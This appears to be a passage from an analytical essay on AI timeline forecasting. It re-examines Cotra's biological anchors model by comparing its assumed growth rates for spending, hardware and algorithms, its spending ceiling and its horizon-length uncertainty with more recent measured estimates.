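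The tournament's spending forecast has been far too low. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 for about $40 million, already more than the median forecast for 2024. GPT-4.5's training run in 2024 cost about $390 million, eleven times the median forecast and more than five times the top of the forecast interval. An 8.4-year doubling time implies that the superforecasters expected the largest run of 2050 to cost about $300 million, a figure developers probably passed less than two years after the tournament ended.

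Many participants multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and some believed those costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed out that technology companies were cutting costs. Participants with higher forecasts started from company budgets or past megaprojects, which is closer to Cotra's method. Some argued that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling without limit.

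If only the starting amount were corrected, to the $400 million that Grok 4's training run cost in 2020 dollars, the rerun's median would move about ten years earlier, to roughly 2081. The rest of the delay comes from assumed growth rates for spending and hardware that are far below recent ones.

### With the growth rates of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training run is growing 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar is growing 1.49-fold. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, uses Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year.

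| | Cotra's rates after 2025 | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Hardware | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Algorithms | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Total before the ceiling | 0.39 | 1.19 |
| Total after the ceiling | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1% ceiling reached | 2042 | 2030 |
| 10% ceiling reached | 2049 | 2032 |
| Largest gain from a 10% ceiling | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Largest gain if algorithms have stopped | 7.5 years | 5.4 years |

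The measured total is equivalent to nearly 16-fold growth a year. Other estimates are lower, mainly because they use slower growth in physical computation. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives about 12-fold, and Astral Codex Ten gives 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten also puts Cotra's expected growth at 3.6-fold a year, but her three rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold.

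With faster growth, the ceiling starts to matter 12 years earlier but changes the predicted arrival date by less. Spending now provides nearly half of all growth, so reaching the ceiling would cause a bigger slowdown than in Cotra's forecast. But hardware and algorithms would still improve a combined 4.5-fold a year, which could make up for a tenfold difference in spending in a year and a half.

If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the ceiling would no longer affect when some requirements become affordable. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would become affordable in 2029, before the largest run reaches 1% of GDP. The long-horizon requirement of 10³⁷ FLOP would become affordable in 2032 with the 1% ceiling and in 2031 with the 10% ceiling.

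These dates depend heavily on the limit to algorithmic progress. At a threefold improvement each year, algorithms would have reached the maximum thousandfold gain that Cotra allowed for the medium-horizon model by 2026. If improvement stopped there, the predicted date for that model would be 2035 with the 1% ceiling and 2031 with the 10% ceiling, so the higher ceiling would again bring the date forward by about four years. There is no sign yet that progress has stopped, but nobody knows how much further algorithms can improve.

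Researchers also disagree about how fast algorithms are improving. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least training computation used to match an existing level of capability halves every two months. At that pace, a tenfold higher ceiling would bring the predicted arrival date forward by only about six months. However, catching up with an existing model may be much easier than making the same improvement at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown what works.

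Falling prices provide a rough check on the threefold estimate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Hardware and algorithms together give a factor of 4.5 in the calculation above. If the threefold estimate is about right, we would expect the price figure to be somewhat higher than 4.5, because it covers running models instead of training them and because competition between sellers also lowers prices.

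Spending growth might also slow before spending reaches the ceiling. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* estimates that computation can grow at its current pace only until around 2030, because each leading company would then need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again on serving customers. If final runs kept taking about 5% of a developer's computing, as at OpenAI, a developer whose largest run cost 1% of GDP would have a computing budget of at least 20% of GDP. Unless runs take a much larger share of the budget, spending on a single run would never reach the 1% ceiling, so raising the ceiling would not change the predicted arrival date.

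### Compared with uncertainty about the requirement

Median estimates of the training compute required range from 10²⁸ FLOP for the human-lifetime anchor to 10⁴¹ FLOP for the evolution anchor, and each has a wide spread. At Cotra's growth rates, those two medians would be reached 43 years apart. Even among the brain-sized models, the short-horizon and long-horizon medians would be reached 17 years apart.

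In the third part of her draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty for these models. Her formula is:

> training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

Here *F* is the computation the model performs for each second of experience, and *H* is the horizon in seconds. The remaining terms give the number of examples needed to train a model with *P* parameters, which are the numbers the model learns. *K* and α are constants that Cotra estimated from machine-learning theory and experiments.

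The training compute required is proportional to the horizon length, so a tenfold longer horizon delays the predicted date exactly as much as a tenfold cut in spending. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible. Three years is about 100 million seconds, or eight orders of magnitude longer than one second, and a tenfold error in the spending ceiling is equivalent to only one of those eight.

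Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. This seems right about the median but is much less reassuring about the spread, because two wrong anchors on opposite sides can leave the median in place while making the early and late probabilities meaningless. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the Astral Codex Ten review, describes the underlying dispute as whether Cotra's method can work at all when its user is so uncertain about the world.

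Crox's update changes the growth rates and the compute requirement separately, so their effects can be compared, although it uses Davidson's model and a different goal, the automation of the whole economy. The original date was 2040. Updating only the growth rates brought it forward to late 2034. Lowering only the requirement, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, brought it forward to 2032. Crox based the lower requirement on an estimate of how much AI research the models of 2024 could automate. Both changes together gave late 2028.

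Experience with recent models may have narrowed the range of horizons. Astral Codex Ten considers seconds too short, because AI can already do most tasks of that length without having transformed the economy, and years too long, because people can usually split big projects into smaller ones. If the right horizon is between an hour and three months, the range still spans a factor of about 2,200, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. That spreads the predicted arrival date over 9 to 13 years at Cotra's growth rates and three to five years at the measured ones. As long as algorithms keep improving, a tenfold higher ceiling changes the date by at most four years at Cotra's rates and one and a half years at the measured ones.
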